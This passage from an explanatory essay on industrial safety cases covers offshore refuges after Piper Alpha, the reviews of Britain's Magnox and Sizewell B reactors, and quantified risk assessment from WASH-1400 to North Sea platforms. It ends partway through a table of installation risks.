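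Very little research existed on how people behave in such an emergency. Wallace says studies of recent disasters, including the King's Cross underground station fire, suggested that people made rational but wrong decisions because they had confusing instructions or misunderstood what was happening, though panic is often blamed. He wanted computer simulations of escapes to include people who choose a bad route or try a blocked one, because a program that sends everyone the best way will make the evacuation look too quick.

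BP therefore analysed steel and walls in the most detail, although smoke caused most of the known deaths on Piper Alpha. This emphasis had some justification, because fire produces the smoke and a wall that could withstand the blast might have saved the control room. BP had also surveyed the ways smoke could get into the refuge, and engineers can find an unsealed hole around a cable without a computer model. But a survey cannot establish whether the refuge would protect the crew for twenty minutes or two hours, and the draft regulations set a minimum time that it had to last.

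BP was not unusually backward. In early 1994, with more than 200 cases to review, the regulator thought it too soon to name new technical problems. Tony Barrell, its head, mentioned only some that the industry already knew about, including smoke and gas ingress and the provision of refuges. Hansard (1992), the record of Parliament, records that the government had commissioned research on refuges. In the same set of answers, a minister was asked how many operators had done the fire, smoke and evacuation studies. The minister said that all had reported on their progress, but gave no numbers.

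### What later models could do

BP made progress on smoke and explosions within a few years, at least for a new platform. It tested models in a wind tunnel for Andrew, a field it planned to open in 1996. *Application of ALARP to the design of the BP Andrew platform* describes how BP's safety specialists joined the design team and calculated the risk of losing the refuge to an explosion or to smoke and gas.

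The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) later paid for a method that covers existing refuges as well. HSE's *Modelling smoke and gas ingress into offshore temporary refuges* starts with a pressure test to measure how much the refuge leaks. Engineers use the result to calculate how often outside air replaces the air inside, then how fast smoke or gas builds up, and then how it affects the people breathing it.

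The middle step is simple to calculate if smoke surrounds the refuge at a constant concentration and mixes evenly once inside. After *t* hours, the concentration inside is 1 − e^(−*nt*) of the concentration outside, where *n* is the number of air changes per hour. A refuge that changes half its air each hour (*n* = 0.5) reaches 39 percent of the outside level after one hour. With better seals and *n* = 0.2, it reaches 18 percent. An operator can use this calculation to decide whether new door seals are worth the money, which BP could not do with any confidence in 1992. Real conditions depart from these assumptions because the wind shifts and people open doors as they come in.

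A companion model, in HSE's *Temporary refuges on offshore installations*, estimates how long workers can stay before heat impairs them. It is meant partly to ensure that they can still make rational decisions about the emergency, so it is also relevant to BP's worry about losing command. However, it does not predict what they will decide before heat impairs them.

### Too many results, and a refuge for nobody

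For the subjects BP could model, the detailed analyses produced vast amounts of material but seldom a clear yes or no. Wendes warned of a "very real danger of information overload". Each answer depended on many assumptions, and BP could not always test what would happen if they were wrong. Its engineers still had to decide what to change on each platform and explain why in a reasonably short document.

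BP tried to control this with a few rules. Engineers were to analyse a concern only as far as needed to settle it, and to identify all the hazards before choosing any remedies. They preferred preventing an accident to limiting the damage. They also considered changing procedures before changing equipment. Changing procedures is cheaper on a working platform but riskier, because a procedure works only if people follow it, even when they are tired on a night shift.

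Other operators also had to be selective. Shell's safety cases ran to 300 or 400 pages each. Amoco looked at hundreds of possible hazards, took the worst cases first and had time to make detailed risk calculations for only some of them. Amerada Hess had an easier job with AH001, a floating production vessel whose wells were far from the crew. It studied 36 ways oil, gas or other dangerous substances could escape, and concluded that dropped loads threatened the vessel only if they landed on its flexible pipes. It then rerouted loads and improved its lifting procedures. Hazard analysis is rarely this straightforward, and most of BP's platforms were not like AH001.

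Wendes feared that too much attention to the refuge would draw effort away from other dangers, especially on small platforms. The draft regulations defined a refuge and set its standards with something like Piper Alpha in mind. A small platform that crews visit only for maintenance also needs a safe way off, but Norman Wong, Amoco's safety manager, told a 1993 conference that the helicopter trip was likely to be a bigger risk there than a major accident on board. The operator might do more good by spending money on safer or fewer flights than on fireproof walls.

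This argument also saved operators money. The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea* (1993), by a Glasgow University professor, complained that operators had begun to challenge the requirement for a refuge on every installation "almost before the ink was dry" on Cullen's report. The complaint may have been fair, but BP still had a good technical point. Barrell acknowledged that Cullen's analysis had mainly concerned large, complex platforms, and said that each operator should work out what refuge its own installation needed and justify it in the safety case. But he refused to drop minimum standards altogether, because Cullen had wanted tough ones to keep up the pressure for improvement.

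## Comparing old reactors with modern standards

Barrell had to decide how a standard written with big platforms in mind should apply to small ones. Britain's nuclear inspectors had faced a similar problem with old reactors since the late 1970s. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the part of HSE that licensed reactors, had to judge the ageing Magnox stations in Long Term Safety Reviews.

The fullest account of these reviews is the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate's 2000 *Report by HM NII on the results of Magnox LTSRs and PSRs*, which covers the Long Term Safety Reviews (LTSRs) and the periodic safety reviews (PSRs) that followed. Because the regulator is describing its own programme, the report is a better guide to what inspectors asked for than to whether that was enough.

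A Magnox reactor is a huge stack of graphite bricks with vertical channels. The channels hold rods of uranium metal in cans of a magnesium alloy called Magnox. When uranium atoms split, they release neutrons, which the graphite slows down so that they can split more atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons, and pushing them into the core stops the reaction. Blowers drive pressurised carbon dioxide through the channels to carry the heat to boilers, which make steam for the turbines. Each reactor at Bradwell in Essex, which started up in 1962, had almost 2,600 fuel channels inside a spherical steel pressure vessel 20 metres across, which held the gas at about nine times atmospheric pressure. Thick concrete around the vessel shielded people from radiation, and steel ducts led through it to boilers outside. Only the last two stations, Oldbury and Wylfa, had concrete pressure vessels, with the boilers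 inside the shield.

### The three demands

The inspectorate worked out the aims of the reviews with each operator in turn, and a government advisory committee endorsed those aims in January 1984. The inspectors had completed their work on the first reviews of the two oldest stations, Calder Hall and Chapelcross, in March 1983, apart from a few issues (Hansard, 1986).

The operator first had to show that the station was currently safe enough, by updating the original safety case to cover two decades of modifications, new working practices and operating experience. On its own, this could have become the kind of documentary archaeology that Haddon-Cave later criticised. The other two demands, which concerned the station's age and modern standards, made that less likely.

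The second demand was to find whatever would limit the station's life. Operators had to examine every structure, system and component that could age or wear out, and identify how it might fail. The pressure vessel and graphite core largely determine how long a Magnox reactor can run, because operators cannot replace them as they can a pump or a cable.

Finally, the operator had to compare the station with modern standards and make any improvements that were reasonably practicable. For this comparison, the inspectors used their own Safety Assessment Principles, which they had first written for reactors in 1979 with new designs in mind. The inspector Andy Trimble (2008) explains in *Background to and experience using the NII's new safety assessment principles* that a modern plant should meet them without much difficulty. For an older plant they are a benchmark, so an operator who found a gap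 had to close it or explain why doing so would not be reasonably practicable. Operators also had to make a limited calculation of the station's total risk, which the next section explains.

The inspectors revised the principles in 1988 and again in 1992, so they judged Bradwell, whose findings came out in 1987, against an earlier edition than the one they used for Wylfa in 1995.

The inspectorate did not prescribe a format. One operator's list of topics included the reactor vessel, aircraft crashes, floods, dropped loads, traffic accidents and the role of the control room staff. Inspectors read the documents, questioned the people who had written them and visited the sites.

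### Twelve problems that most stations shared

The reviews of Berkeley and Bradwell produced 12 issues that seemed likely to apply to most of the other stations. In 1988 the operators agreed to start work on these "generic issues" at every station immediately, alongside the individual reviews. This was sensible because the findings for Wylfa were still seven years off. If Bradwell lacked an emergency system and Wylfa probably did too, the operators could act before Wylfa's review was finished.

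One of the most serious shortcomings was that the stations had no way to shut down the reactor other than the control rods. A reactor has many rods, so a few can stick without much harm. But an earthquake or a shift in the graphite could bend many channels at once, and a large number of rods might then jam. The inspectorate wanted a second, different means of shutdown that staff could start from the main control room. At Oldbury and Wylfa, the operator also fitted articulated rods, whose joints let them follow a bent channel.

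Engineers call this kind of protection "diverse", meaning that the backup works differently from the thing it backs up. Suppose a pump fails to start once in every 100 attempts. Two pumps that fail independently will both fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if both are in the same pump house, and something disables the pump house once in 1,000 attempts, both will fail about 11 times in 10,000, mostly because of the shared cause. Adding a third identical pump in the same building would hardly help.

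Cooling had the same weakness. Uranium fuel keeps giving off heat after the reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive. This heat is about 6 percent of full power just after shutdown and about 1 percent a few hours later. Each Bradwell reactor produced around 500 megawatts of heat at full power, so it would still have produced about 30 megawatts just after an emergency shutdown. The boilers needed water to remove that heat. The inspectorate required a diverse water supply, and the operator added emergency feed systems at Bradwell.

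The operators also had to show that the gas would keep moving if the blowers stopped. Hot gas rises out of the core, cools in the boilers and sinks back, so with the right layout it can circulate without blowers. Analysts showed that this worked reliably at Bradwell while the gas was under pressure. If a leak lowers the pressure, the gas becomes less dense and carries far less heat.

Nobody had established how large an earthquake the stations could survive. Their operators first aimed to show that they could shut down and cool the reactors after shaking of 0.1g, a sideways push equal to a tenth of an object's weight. The inspectors wanted a margin above that, and the operator of most of the stations chose to test them against the earthquake expected once in 10,000 years. A station has about a 0.4 percent chance of experiencing one that large in 40 years of operation. Much of the resulting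 work was ordinary building work, such as strengthening masonry walls at Oldbury and strapping down emergency batteries at Sizewell A so that they would not fall off their racks and leave pumps without power.

The steel vessels raised a harder problem. The builders had pressure-tested each one before the reactor started up, which was good evidence that it could withstand the pressure at the time. But a crack too small to burst the vessel then could have grown since, and inspections during the reactor's life had not covered the full thickness of the welds behind the concrete shield. Those welds are difficult to reach, so the inspectorate asked operators to consider how far they could reasonably extend the inspections.

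The operators also had to prove that cracks left over from the pressure test could not grow to failure during the station's life. Another part of the argument was "leak before break", which means that a crack should grow through the wall and leak gas while still too short to tear the vessel open. This protects people only if somebody detects the leak in time, so the inspectorate also asked for evidence of the detection equipment and procedures.

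Some of the safety cases also relied on staff taking the right action within a set time after a fault, but nobody had shown that they could. A case might, for instance, assume that someone opens a valve within half an hour. That person has to notice the fault, understand it, reach the valve and turn it, possibly in the dark. The inspectorate wanted evidence that such actions were practicable. It also asked operators to consider a second room with instruments in case the main control room became uninhabitable, as Piper Alpha's did. The operators installed these rooms, which were called "emergency indication centres".

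The other issues were ageing, fire protection, cranes, the refuelling machines, the strength of the concrete shield and radiation doses to workers and neighbours. If an operator claimed neighbours received little radiation because they spent little time near the fence, it had to survey their habits to prove it.

In 1994 the inspectorate put the operators' spending on the 12 issues at about £100 million, excluding work specific to each station. If the eight stations still running shared this equally, each spent around £12 million, roughly twice what Wilkinson's oil company paid to fix the missing valves on one platform. The inspectorate called the programme, which was its own idea, "a major success story", though the earthquake issue was still open in 2000. But the stations did get new equipment, and several got it years earlier than if they had waited for their own reviews.

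### What the inspectors asked of each station

In addition to the generic issues, the inspectors gave each station a list of further work. The table covers the stations still operating in the late 1990s.

| Station | Started generating | First review: findings published | Key requirements | Second review: result announced | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calder Hall and Chapelcross | 1956 and 1958 | 1990 | 19, on top of 65 earlier recommendations | 1996 | 35 |
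| Bradwell | 1962 | 1987 | 17 | 1992 | 48 |
| Hinkley Point A | 1965 | 1991 | 49 | 1995 | 20 |
| Dungeness A | 1966 | 1994 | 43 | 1996 | 21 |
| Sizewell A | 1966 | 1995 | 45 | 1996 | 30 |
| Oldbury | 1968 | 1995 | 32 | 1998 | 19 |
| Wylfa | 1971 | 1995 | 30 | Due in 2004 | Not yet known |

The number of requirements is a poor guide to which station was the most dangerous, because one requirement might call for a new electrical supply and another for a missing calculation. The reviews were supposed to decide whether stations could run beyond 20 to 25 years, but Wylfa was the only one under 25 when its findings came out, and Sizewell A was 29. In the meantime, the reactors had kept running under the ordinary controls, which included a shutdown for inspection about every two years and a ban on restarting until the inspectorate agreed.

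### Why three stations closed

Berkeley, Hunterston A and Trawsfynydd closed between 1989 and 1993. The operator gave an economic reason each time, and the inspectors had recently asked for expensive work at all three.

In their 1988 report on Berkeley, the inspectors listed complicated inspections and changes to equipment, and wanted a satisfactory programme for this work by March 1989. The operator shut the station on 31 March 1989, for "economic, not safety, reasons". Hunterston A did well in its review. The inspectors identified nothing that would rule out running it until 1994, but they would not let it run past March 1990 unless the operator had resolved all the key requirements. In March 1989 the operator announced that it would close the station by March 1990, again for economic reasons.

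Trawsfynydd, in north Wales, had a more serious technical problem. Its unusual design had exposed the steel pressure vessels to more than twice as many neutrons as any other Magnox vessel. Neutrons knock atoms in the steel out of place, which makes the steel harder but less able to stretch around the tip of a crack. This kind of steel turns brittle when cold, and the damage raises the temperature at which that happens. The risk is therefore greatest during start-up and shutdown, when the vessel may be under pressure while fairly cool.

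A crack of depth *a* in steel under a stress σ becomes unstable when σ√(π*a*) reaches the steel's toughness, *K*, so the deepest crack the vessel can tolerate is *K*²/(πσ²). If radiation halves the toughness, that depth falls to a quarter, and inspections that once found cracks well before they became unstable may no longer do so. An operator can recover some margin by keeping the vessel warmer or the pressure lower, but at lower pressure there is less gas to carry heat, which leaves less electricity to sell.

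Trawsfynydd's reactors had been idle since February 1991 while the operator tried to produce a better safety case for the vessels. In July 1993 it gave up and decided to close them, citing the economic penalties of keeping adequate safety margins. The inspectorate said none of the other outstanding requirements would have stopped the reactors restarting, so the vessels were the safety obstacle.

The inspectorate's report is not quite consistent about why these stations closed. Its introduction says that the operators closed all three because their continued operation "could not be justified", but it later stresses the economics. These explanations can both be true. At Berkeley and Hunterston A, the inspectors had not found the reactors too dangerous to run, but they had made longer operation conditional on costly improvements. Under ALARP, an operator may not refuse a reasonable improvement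 because it can't afford it, but it may close the station if it decides that the station isn't worth improving.

### A second round, mostly of calculations

In 1990 the inspectorate made a regular review a condition of every nuclear site licence, and agreed with the operators to hold one every ten years. Bradwell was the first station reviewed, and in 1992 it received permission to run beyond 30 years, with 48 new requirements. The operator had to complete nine "major" ones before restarting the reactors. Another 17 were "key", 21 were "minor", and the last was to finish the operator's own list of improvements.

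Bradwell needed 48 more things five years after its first review, but the second round generally called for fewer changes to equipment than the first, and most of the inspectors' findings concerned analysis. They wanted better evidence about how faults would develop, how staff would respond, where hot gas would go if a duct broke, and whether the reactor's internal supports were sound. The station also got some new hardware, including diverse shutdown protection and improvements to its backup electricity supply.

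All the second-round programmes overran. Urgent work at the stations sometimes took priority, some of the analysis was harder than expected, and a few calculations revealed new problems that the operators then had to solve. There were also too few specialists to write the safety arguments and, at the inspectorate, to check them. BP had run short of the same kind of specialists.

These delays built up in the earthquake work, for example. Better methods of analysis appeared after the first reviews, so the operators had to reassess equipment they had already studied. At Dungeness A, routine inspections found new problems in the buildings, which then needed more analysis and strengthening. Some changes had to wait for a reactor to shut down. At Wylfa the inspectorate expected the work to last into 2003, some 15 years after the operators had agreed to tackle the generic issues.

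By 2000 the inspectorate wanted tighter deadlines. It proposed that operators start each review at least three years before the decision date and finish all significant improvements by that date. A station could run with a significant improvement unfinished only if the operator had a realistic programme, enough people to carry it out and an argument that the risk in the meantime was ALARP. Most of these rules came too late for the Magnox stations. Bradwell's operator had already stopped preparing its next review after deciding to close the station by March 2002, and the other stations with steel vessels were due to close before their next reviews.

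### Whether the reactors should have kept running

The inspectorate maintained throughout the work that the operating stations were safe enough to keep running. But in June 1986, seven weeks after the Chernobyl disaster, the MP Simon Hughes asked the government for a timetable for phasing out the older Magnox stations. Hansard records the minister's reply that there were no firm closure plans and that, according to the operators, the stations continued to "meet stringent safety standards".

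Hughes had asked a fair question, and the minister's answer, which relied on assurances from the companies that wanted to keep the stations open, did not hold up well. Hansard (1988) shows that the inspectorate had published its findings on Berkeley and Bradwell by April 1988. Those reviews led it to demand a second means of shutdown and a diverse supply of cooling water.

The inspectorate had a stronger position than the minister because it admitted that the stations fell short of modern standards. A missing backup matters only if the main system fails, so running for two or three more years while engineers fit the backup adds limited risk. The inspectors could also refuse to let a reactor restart. But their 2000 report gives no figure for the added risk, so readers have to take the inspectors' judgement on trust.

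This reasoning also works only for gaps that somebody has found. In 1995, the inspectorate published a favourable verdict on the first review of Sizewell A. The operator shut both reactors that December for inspections connected with the second review. The inspections found defective welds in three of Reactor 2's boiler shells, which hold the same pressurised gas as the reactor vessel. Reactor 2 stayed shut until the inspectorate approved its restart in March 1999, after extensive repairs.

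Hinkley Point A is a more troubling case. In 1991 the inspectors had doubts about the welds in its reactor vessels and cleared them only until the end of that year. The operator supplied more data, and the station passed its second review in 1995. In December 1999 new doubts about the vessel steel undermined the safety case, and both reactors stayed shut. The operator submitted a revised case in March 2000, but the inspectors wanted more assurance, which the operator thought would be expensive to provide. In May it closed the station "for business reasons".

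In both cases the system worked to the extent that serious doubt kept a reactor shut, even at great expense to its operator. But both stations had been running on safety cases, accepted by the inspectorate, that turned out to be wrong or uncertain about a major part of the pressure circuit. The inspectorate was probably right that the known gaps could wait a few years. It had less reason to be confident about the condition of steel that nobody had fully examined. Physical inspection at Sizewell A revealed more about the steel's condition than another round of paperwork would have.

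### The ten-yearly review today

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now does the inspectorate's job, and operators still have to review their safety cases every ten years. According to *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026), from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, the operator reviews the past decade and looks ahead to the next, taking account of modern standards, ageing and obsolete equipment. If an inspection casts doubt on the safety case before the next review, the operator must resolve the problem to ONR's satisfaction or stop generating, so passing a review does not guarantee ten years of operation.

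Sizewell B, which began generating in 1995, is Britain's only working pressurised water reactor. World Nuclear News' *Sizewell B cleared for continued operation* reported that the station's second safety review had cleared it to run until 2025. EDF, the operator, began the third review in 2021 and submitted it in January 2024, concluding that the station was safe to run until at least 2035. EDF found no problem serious enough to need action before ONR's decision, but it listed 42 recommendations that were significant for nuclear safety and 295 smaller ones.

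The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Assessment of the Third Periodic Safety Review (PSR3)* (2025) was much more critical. Specialists judged the review adequate in 12 of 15 assessments, including all the engineering ones. They judged it inadequate on how the station would behave in a fault, hazards that start on the site (such as fires and burst pipes), and hazards from outside.

On faults, EDF argued that the original safety case, by then about thirty years old, was still essentially fit for purpose, and that its earlier reviews had considered the standards of their day. The inspector replied that EDF had not shown it had considered current standards. The inspector was repeating the third demand of the Magnox reviews, this time for a station that was new when those reviews were ending.

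The inspector found that EDF had not properly worked out how severe a flood, rainstorm or heatwave the station should be able to withstand. EDF had also given only limited thought to climate change, although the station is on the Suffolk coast and the company wants to run it until 2055.

ONR also found that EDF had not finished the work from the previous review. ONR expects improvements within two years of a review's decision date, which for that review was January 2015. Ten years later, EDF had still not fully dealt with the risk of flooding from the pipes of the essential service water system. EDF said the outstanding items posed less risk than they had at the time of the second review and needed no immediate response, but accepted that progress had been too slow.

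EDF's independent assurance team had already reviewed the submission, and its nuclear safety committee had supported it. ONR had pointed out some of the same shortcomings in earlier reviews of EDF's gas-cooled stations, so EDF opened an investigation into why it had not learned from those reviews.

ONR raised 16 findings, told EDF to redo two of the main reports, and said it could not judge whether Sizewell B was suitable to run from 2025 to 2035 until it had adequate versions. It let the station keep operating because its inspectors had identified no immediate safety concerns. On faults, at least, that offers limited reassurance, because the inspector covering them had assessed the quality of EDF's review and not the safety case itself.

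As with the Magnox stations, the regulator also has a more frequent check. Sizewell B shuts down every 18 months for refuelling and inspection, and needs consent from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to restart. During the 2026 shutdown, a monitoring system indicated a possible loose part in one of the steam generators. ONR's *Consent to Start up the Sizewell B Reactor* (2026) describes how EDF searched the generator and found no loose part, no damage and no clear cause for the alarm. ONR accepted that the existing safety case covered a restart, with extra guidance for the operating staff.

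In July 2026 the government and EDF agreed terms for running Sizewell B until 2055, according to World Nuclear News' *Sizewell B lifetime extension terms agreed to 2055* (2026). EDF will spend £800 million on refurbishment over 15 years, including new pipework, valves and pumps. It must submit the fourth review by January 2034, however long it takes to fix the third. ONR's decision is due in January 2035, the year the station was originally supposed to close.

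## Calculating the total risk of an installation

The Magnox reviews left each operator with a list of shortcomings, but nobody could tell from the list which shortcoming was most likely to kill somebody, or how dangerous the station was as a whole. Engineers use quantified risk assessment (QRA) to answer both questions.

### From a gas leak to a number of deaths

The calculation needs two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows the ways it could turn out. A fault tree, the method Scania wanted to use again, starts with a failure and works back to its possible causes.

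In a made-up example, a platform has a gas leak about once every ten years, and one leak in 20 catches fire. The fire kills one person on average if the water spray works and 20 if it fails.

The fault tree gives the chance that the spray fails, which happens if the detector misses the fire or if neither of the two pumps starts. The detector misses 2 percent of fires. Each pump fails to start 10 percent of the time, so if they fail independently, both fail 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). The spray therefore fails in about 3 percent of fires. Analysts multiply the chances when several things must all go wrong and add them when any one is enough. Adding is accurate as long as the chances are small.

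The 3 percent then goes into the event tree:

| How the leak turns out | Times a year | Deaths each time | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fire | 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 | 0 | 0 |
| Fire, spray works | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.97 = 0.00485 | 1 | 0.00485 |
| Fire, spray fails | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.00015 | 20 | 0.003 |
| Total | | | 0.00785 |

This leak kills about 0.008 people a year on average, or one every 130 years or so. The analysts do the same calculation for every other accident on their list, such as ship collisions, dropped loads and helicopter crashes. If accident *i* happens *fᵢ* times a year and kills *Nᵢ* people on average, the total is Σ*fᵢNᵢ*. Offshore engineers call this the potential loss of life. Nuclear analysts often stop earlier and add up only the chances of melting the reactor core. The Magnox operators had to do only a limited version of this kind of calculation.

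The weakest step in the example is the assumption that the pumps fail independently. Suppose one fire in five starts with an explosion that wrecks both pumps. The spray then fails in about 22 percent of fires, and the expected deaths more than triple, to 0.026 a year. An analyst who had not thought of the explosion would still get 0.008, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

### The first whole-plant calculation

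Analysts can calculate the risk of driving from accident records, without an event tree. In 1971 Americans had about 15 million car accidents, and one in 300 killed somebody, which makes 50,000 deaths. They couldn't calculate the risk of reactors this way because the United States had only about 50 commercial reactors in the mid-1970s, and none had yet had an accident that released much radioactivity. An official study in 1957 had estimated how bad such an accident could be, but included little analysis of how likely it was.

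In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate both. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), an article for the American Nuclear Society, describes how Rasmussen persuaded Stephen Hanauer, one of the Commission's advisers, that the method could work. Hanauer still wondered whether they dared to start before they knew how, because earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent.

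The work took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. They studied two plants that were about to start up, Surry in Virginia (a pressurised water reactor) and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania (a boiling water reactor). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors running, the chance of a core melt somewhere among them would be about 1 in 200 each year.

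The ranking of accidents was the more useful result. Reactor designers worried a great deal about a large pipe suddenly breaking and emptying the reactor of cooling water. At Surry, the team found that breaks wider than six inches would melt the core about 3 times in a million reactor-years, and leaks from holes between half an inch and two inches wide about 20 times. The small leaks were ten times as likely as the large breaks, and the emergency cooling system for small leaks was not much more reliable than the one for large breaks.

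At Peach Bottom, ordinary shutdowns contributed most to the risk. The reactor would shut down about ten times a year, and each time the fuel would go on producing heat that had to be removed. The team estimated a 1.6 in a million chance that all the heat removal systems would fail after a given shutdown. At ten shutdowns a year, that gave 16 core melts per million reactor-years, which the team rounded up to 20.

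One calculation for Surry shows how an event tree accounts for connected failures. The plant would lose its outside electricity supply about once in five years (0.2 a year). The backup system that fed water to the boilers would then fail about 1.5 times in 10,000. In one case in five, engineers would not restore the supply within about an hour, soon enough to save the core. Multiplying 0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 gives 6 core melts in a million reactor-years. With outside electricity available, the backup system would have failed only 0.4 times in 10,000. It was less reliable in a blackout mainly because some of its pumps were electric, and Surry's two reactors shared a diesel generator that could serve only one of them at a time. A team that used the ordinary failure rate would have underestimated the accident's probability by a factor of almost four.

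The team also found a serious fault that was cheap to fix. Two valves in a row kept the reactor's high-pressure water out of some low-pressure pipes that ran outside the containment building. One valve could stick open without anyone knowing. If the other then broke, the pipes would almost certainly burst and radioactivity could escape. This accident was fairly unlikely, at 4 in a million reactor-years, but it was the main cause of the largest releases at Surry. Testing each valve every month would make it about 20 times less likely.

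### How wrong the total could be

The study was controversial from the start, and in 1977 the Commission appointed a group of seven, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. The group included both critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* and recommended that the Commission use it more. They also noted that engineers had already dealt with the valve problem at the reactors that had it.

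The reviewers were much more critical of the total. Rasmussen's team had said that its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of about five either way, which would put the chance of a core melt between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000. Lewis and colleagues thought five was too small but could not say what the right number was. Lewis said in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that they had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk itself, but were sure it had greatly understated the uncertainty.

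Some of their reasons concerned sparse data. For one calculation, Rasmussen's team knew that several valves had failed at about the same time after a fire started. The team used that single time to derive a whole curve for how likely such a valve was to keep working as a fire went on.

Other problems came from how the team handled failures with a common cause. To estimate the damage from an earthquake, for example, it needed the chance that two safety systems would fail together. For a moderate earthquake, that chance was 1 in a million if the systems failed independently and 1 in 1,000 if one failure always went with the other. The team had no good evidence for anything in between, so it took the square root of their product, about 3 in 100,000. This figure is only the geometric midpoint of a range whose top is a thousand times its bottom, though it looks like a measurement. The team used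 the same kind of average for control rods that failed to go in, and Lewis and colleagues called it arbitrary.

Some of the errors made the reactors look more dangerous than they were. The team gave little credit for the chance that operators would improvise a way to control an accident. It also moved 10 percent of the probability of each size of release into the sizes next to it, to allow for uncertainty about how much would escape. Lewis and colleagues called this procedure "plain wrong". For one category of release at Surry, it raised the estimated chance from less than 1 in a million to 6 in a million.

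Science Applications, Inc., which had helped with the original calculations, replied in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. But the company also found that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, which largely concedes the reviewers' main point. The Commission sided with the reviewers and, according to the campaign group WISE International, announced that it "does not regard as reliable" the study's figure for the overall risk.

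### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, six months after the review came out, the pumps that fed water to the boilers at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor shut down, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, as a small leak would. The operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted.

The accident at Three Mile Island strongly supported the study's ranking. Rasmussen's team had found small leaks, human errors and unplanned shutdowns to be important, and all three were involved in the accident. Lewis and colleagues had already pointed out this finding, and that the Commission had not changed its research or regulation enough to reflect it. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactivity, which also fitted the team's expectation that the most likely kind of core melt would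 kill nobody outside the plant.

The Three Mile Island accident gave less support to the study's estimate of the total risk of a core melt. If American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then, the estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implied only a 2 percent chance of a core melt in that time. At the upper end of the study's range, 1 in 4,000, the chance was about 10 percent. One accident can't settle whether the estimate was too low, especially as the Three Mile Island reactor was a different design from Surry, but wider error bars would have made the accident less surprising.

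### Examining every plant

Lewis and colleagues had complained that Rasmussen's team applied the results for two reactors to 100, although reactors differ. In November 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked every company with a reactor licence to examine its own plant, identify the most likely severe accidents, estimate the chances of core damage and of a release, and reduce those chances if necessary. The companies submitted 75 examinations covering 108 reactors. In 1997 the Commission reported that all but two, for Crystal River and Susquehanna, had met the intent of its request.

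The Nuclear Regulatory Commission summarized the results in *Individual Plant Examination Program* (NUREG-1560). The main purpose of the examinations had been to find "vulnerabilities", but the Commission never defined the word, and each company chose its own definition. According to *Perspectives on plant vulnerabilities & other plant and containment improvements* (1996), companies explicitly reported vulnerabilities at only 20 percent of the plants. Most companies nevertheless proposed improvements for problems they had not called vulnerabilities.

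The 20 percent figure is therefore nearly useless as a measure of how many plants had serious weaknesses. A company had an obvious reason not to tell its regulator that its reactor was vulnerable, and it could avoid doing so by choosing a strict definition of vulnerability. The improvements are better evidence that the work was worthwhile, because a company had little reason to volunteer to spend money on a problem it didn't believe in. Comparing the totals from different plants can also mislead, because they depended on each company's modelling assumptions as well as on its reactor.

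None of these American studies was a safety case, which has to judge whether the risk of one installation is acceptable and defend that judgement. Rasmussen's team left that judgement to "a broader segment of society". The plant examinations came closer, since each company studied its own reactor and was supposed to act on what it found. But the companies did not have to argue that their risks were as low as reasonably practicable, and they kept their licences by complying with the Commission's rules.

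The American and British regulators also had different roles. When companies later examined earthquakes, fires, floods and other outside events, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission checked whether each company's process could find serious weaknesses, but did not try to verify the results. In a British safety case, the risk calculation is only one piece of the evidence, and the regulator can reject the whole case.

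### Thirteen North Sea installations

Offshore operators did this kind of calculation for their safety cases in the early 1990s. For its 1995 evaluation of the regulations, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found 13 safety cases with enough figures to compare the risk before and after the planned remedial work.

Each operator had estimated the individual risk, meaning a worker's chance of being killed in a year. HSE converted this to expected deaths a year by multiplying it by twice the number of people on board, because for each person offshore another was at home between shifts. Installation 9, a steel platform from 1978, had 155 people on board, so 310 people worked there. The operator put the individual risk at 0.0039 a year, and 310 × 0.0039 is about 1.21 deaths a year. It expected the remedial work to reduce the risk to 0.00083, or about 0.26 deaths a year.

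The table below does the same for all 13. It gives individual risk as expected deaths a year per 10,000 workers.

| No. | Type | Started | On board | Individual risk before | Individual risk after | Deaths a year before | Deaths a year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Floating production unit | 1981 | 120 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Concrete platform | 1970 | 183 | 25 | 6.2 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
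| 3 | Tension leg platform (floating, tied to the seabed) | 1981 | 77 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 4 | Steel platform | 1993 | 146 | 11 | 4.4 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 5 | Semi-submersible | 1981 | 90 | 10 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 6 | Normally unmanned | 1990 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | Normally unmanned | 1990 | 7 | 52 | 52 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 8 | Complex | 1968 | 43 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 9 | Steel platform | 1978 | 155 | 39 | 8.3 | 1.21 | 0.26 |
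| 10 | Complex | 1972 | 43 | 6 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 11 | Normally unmanned | 1989 | 11 | 17 | 7.7 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
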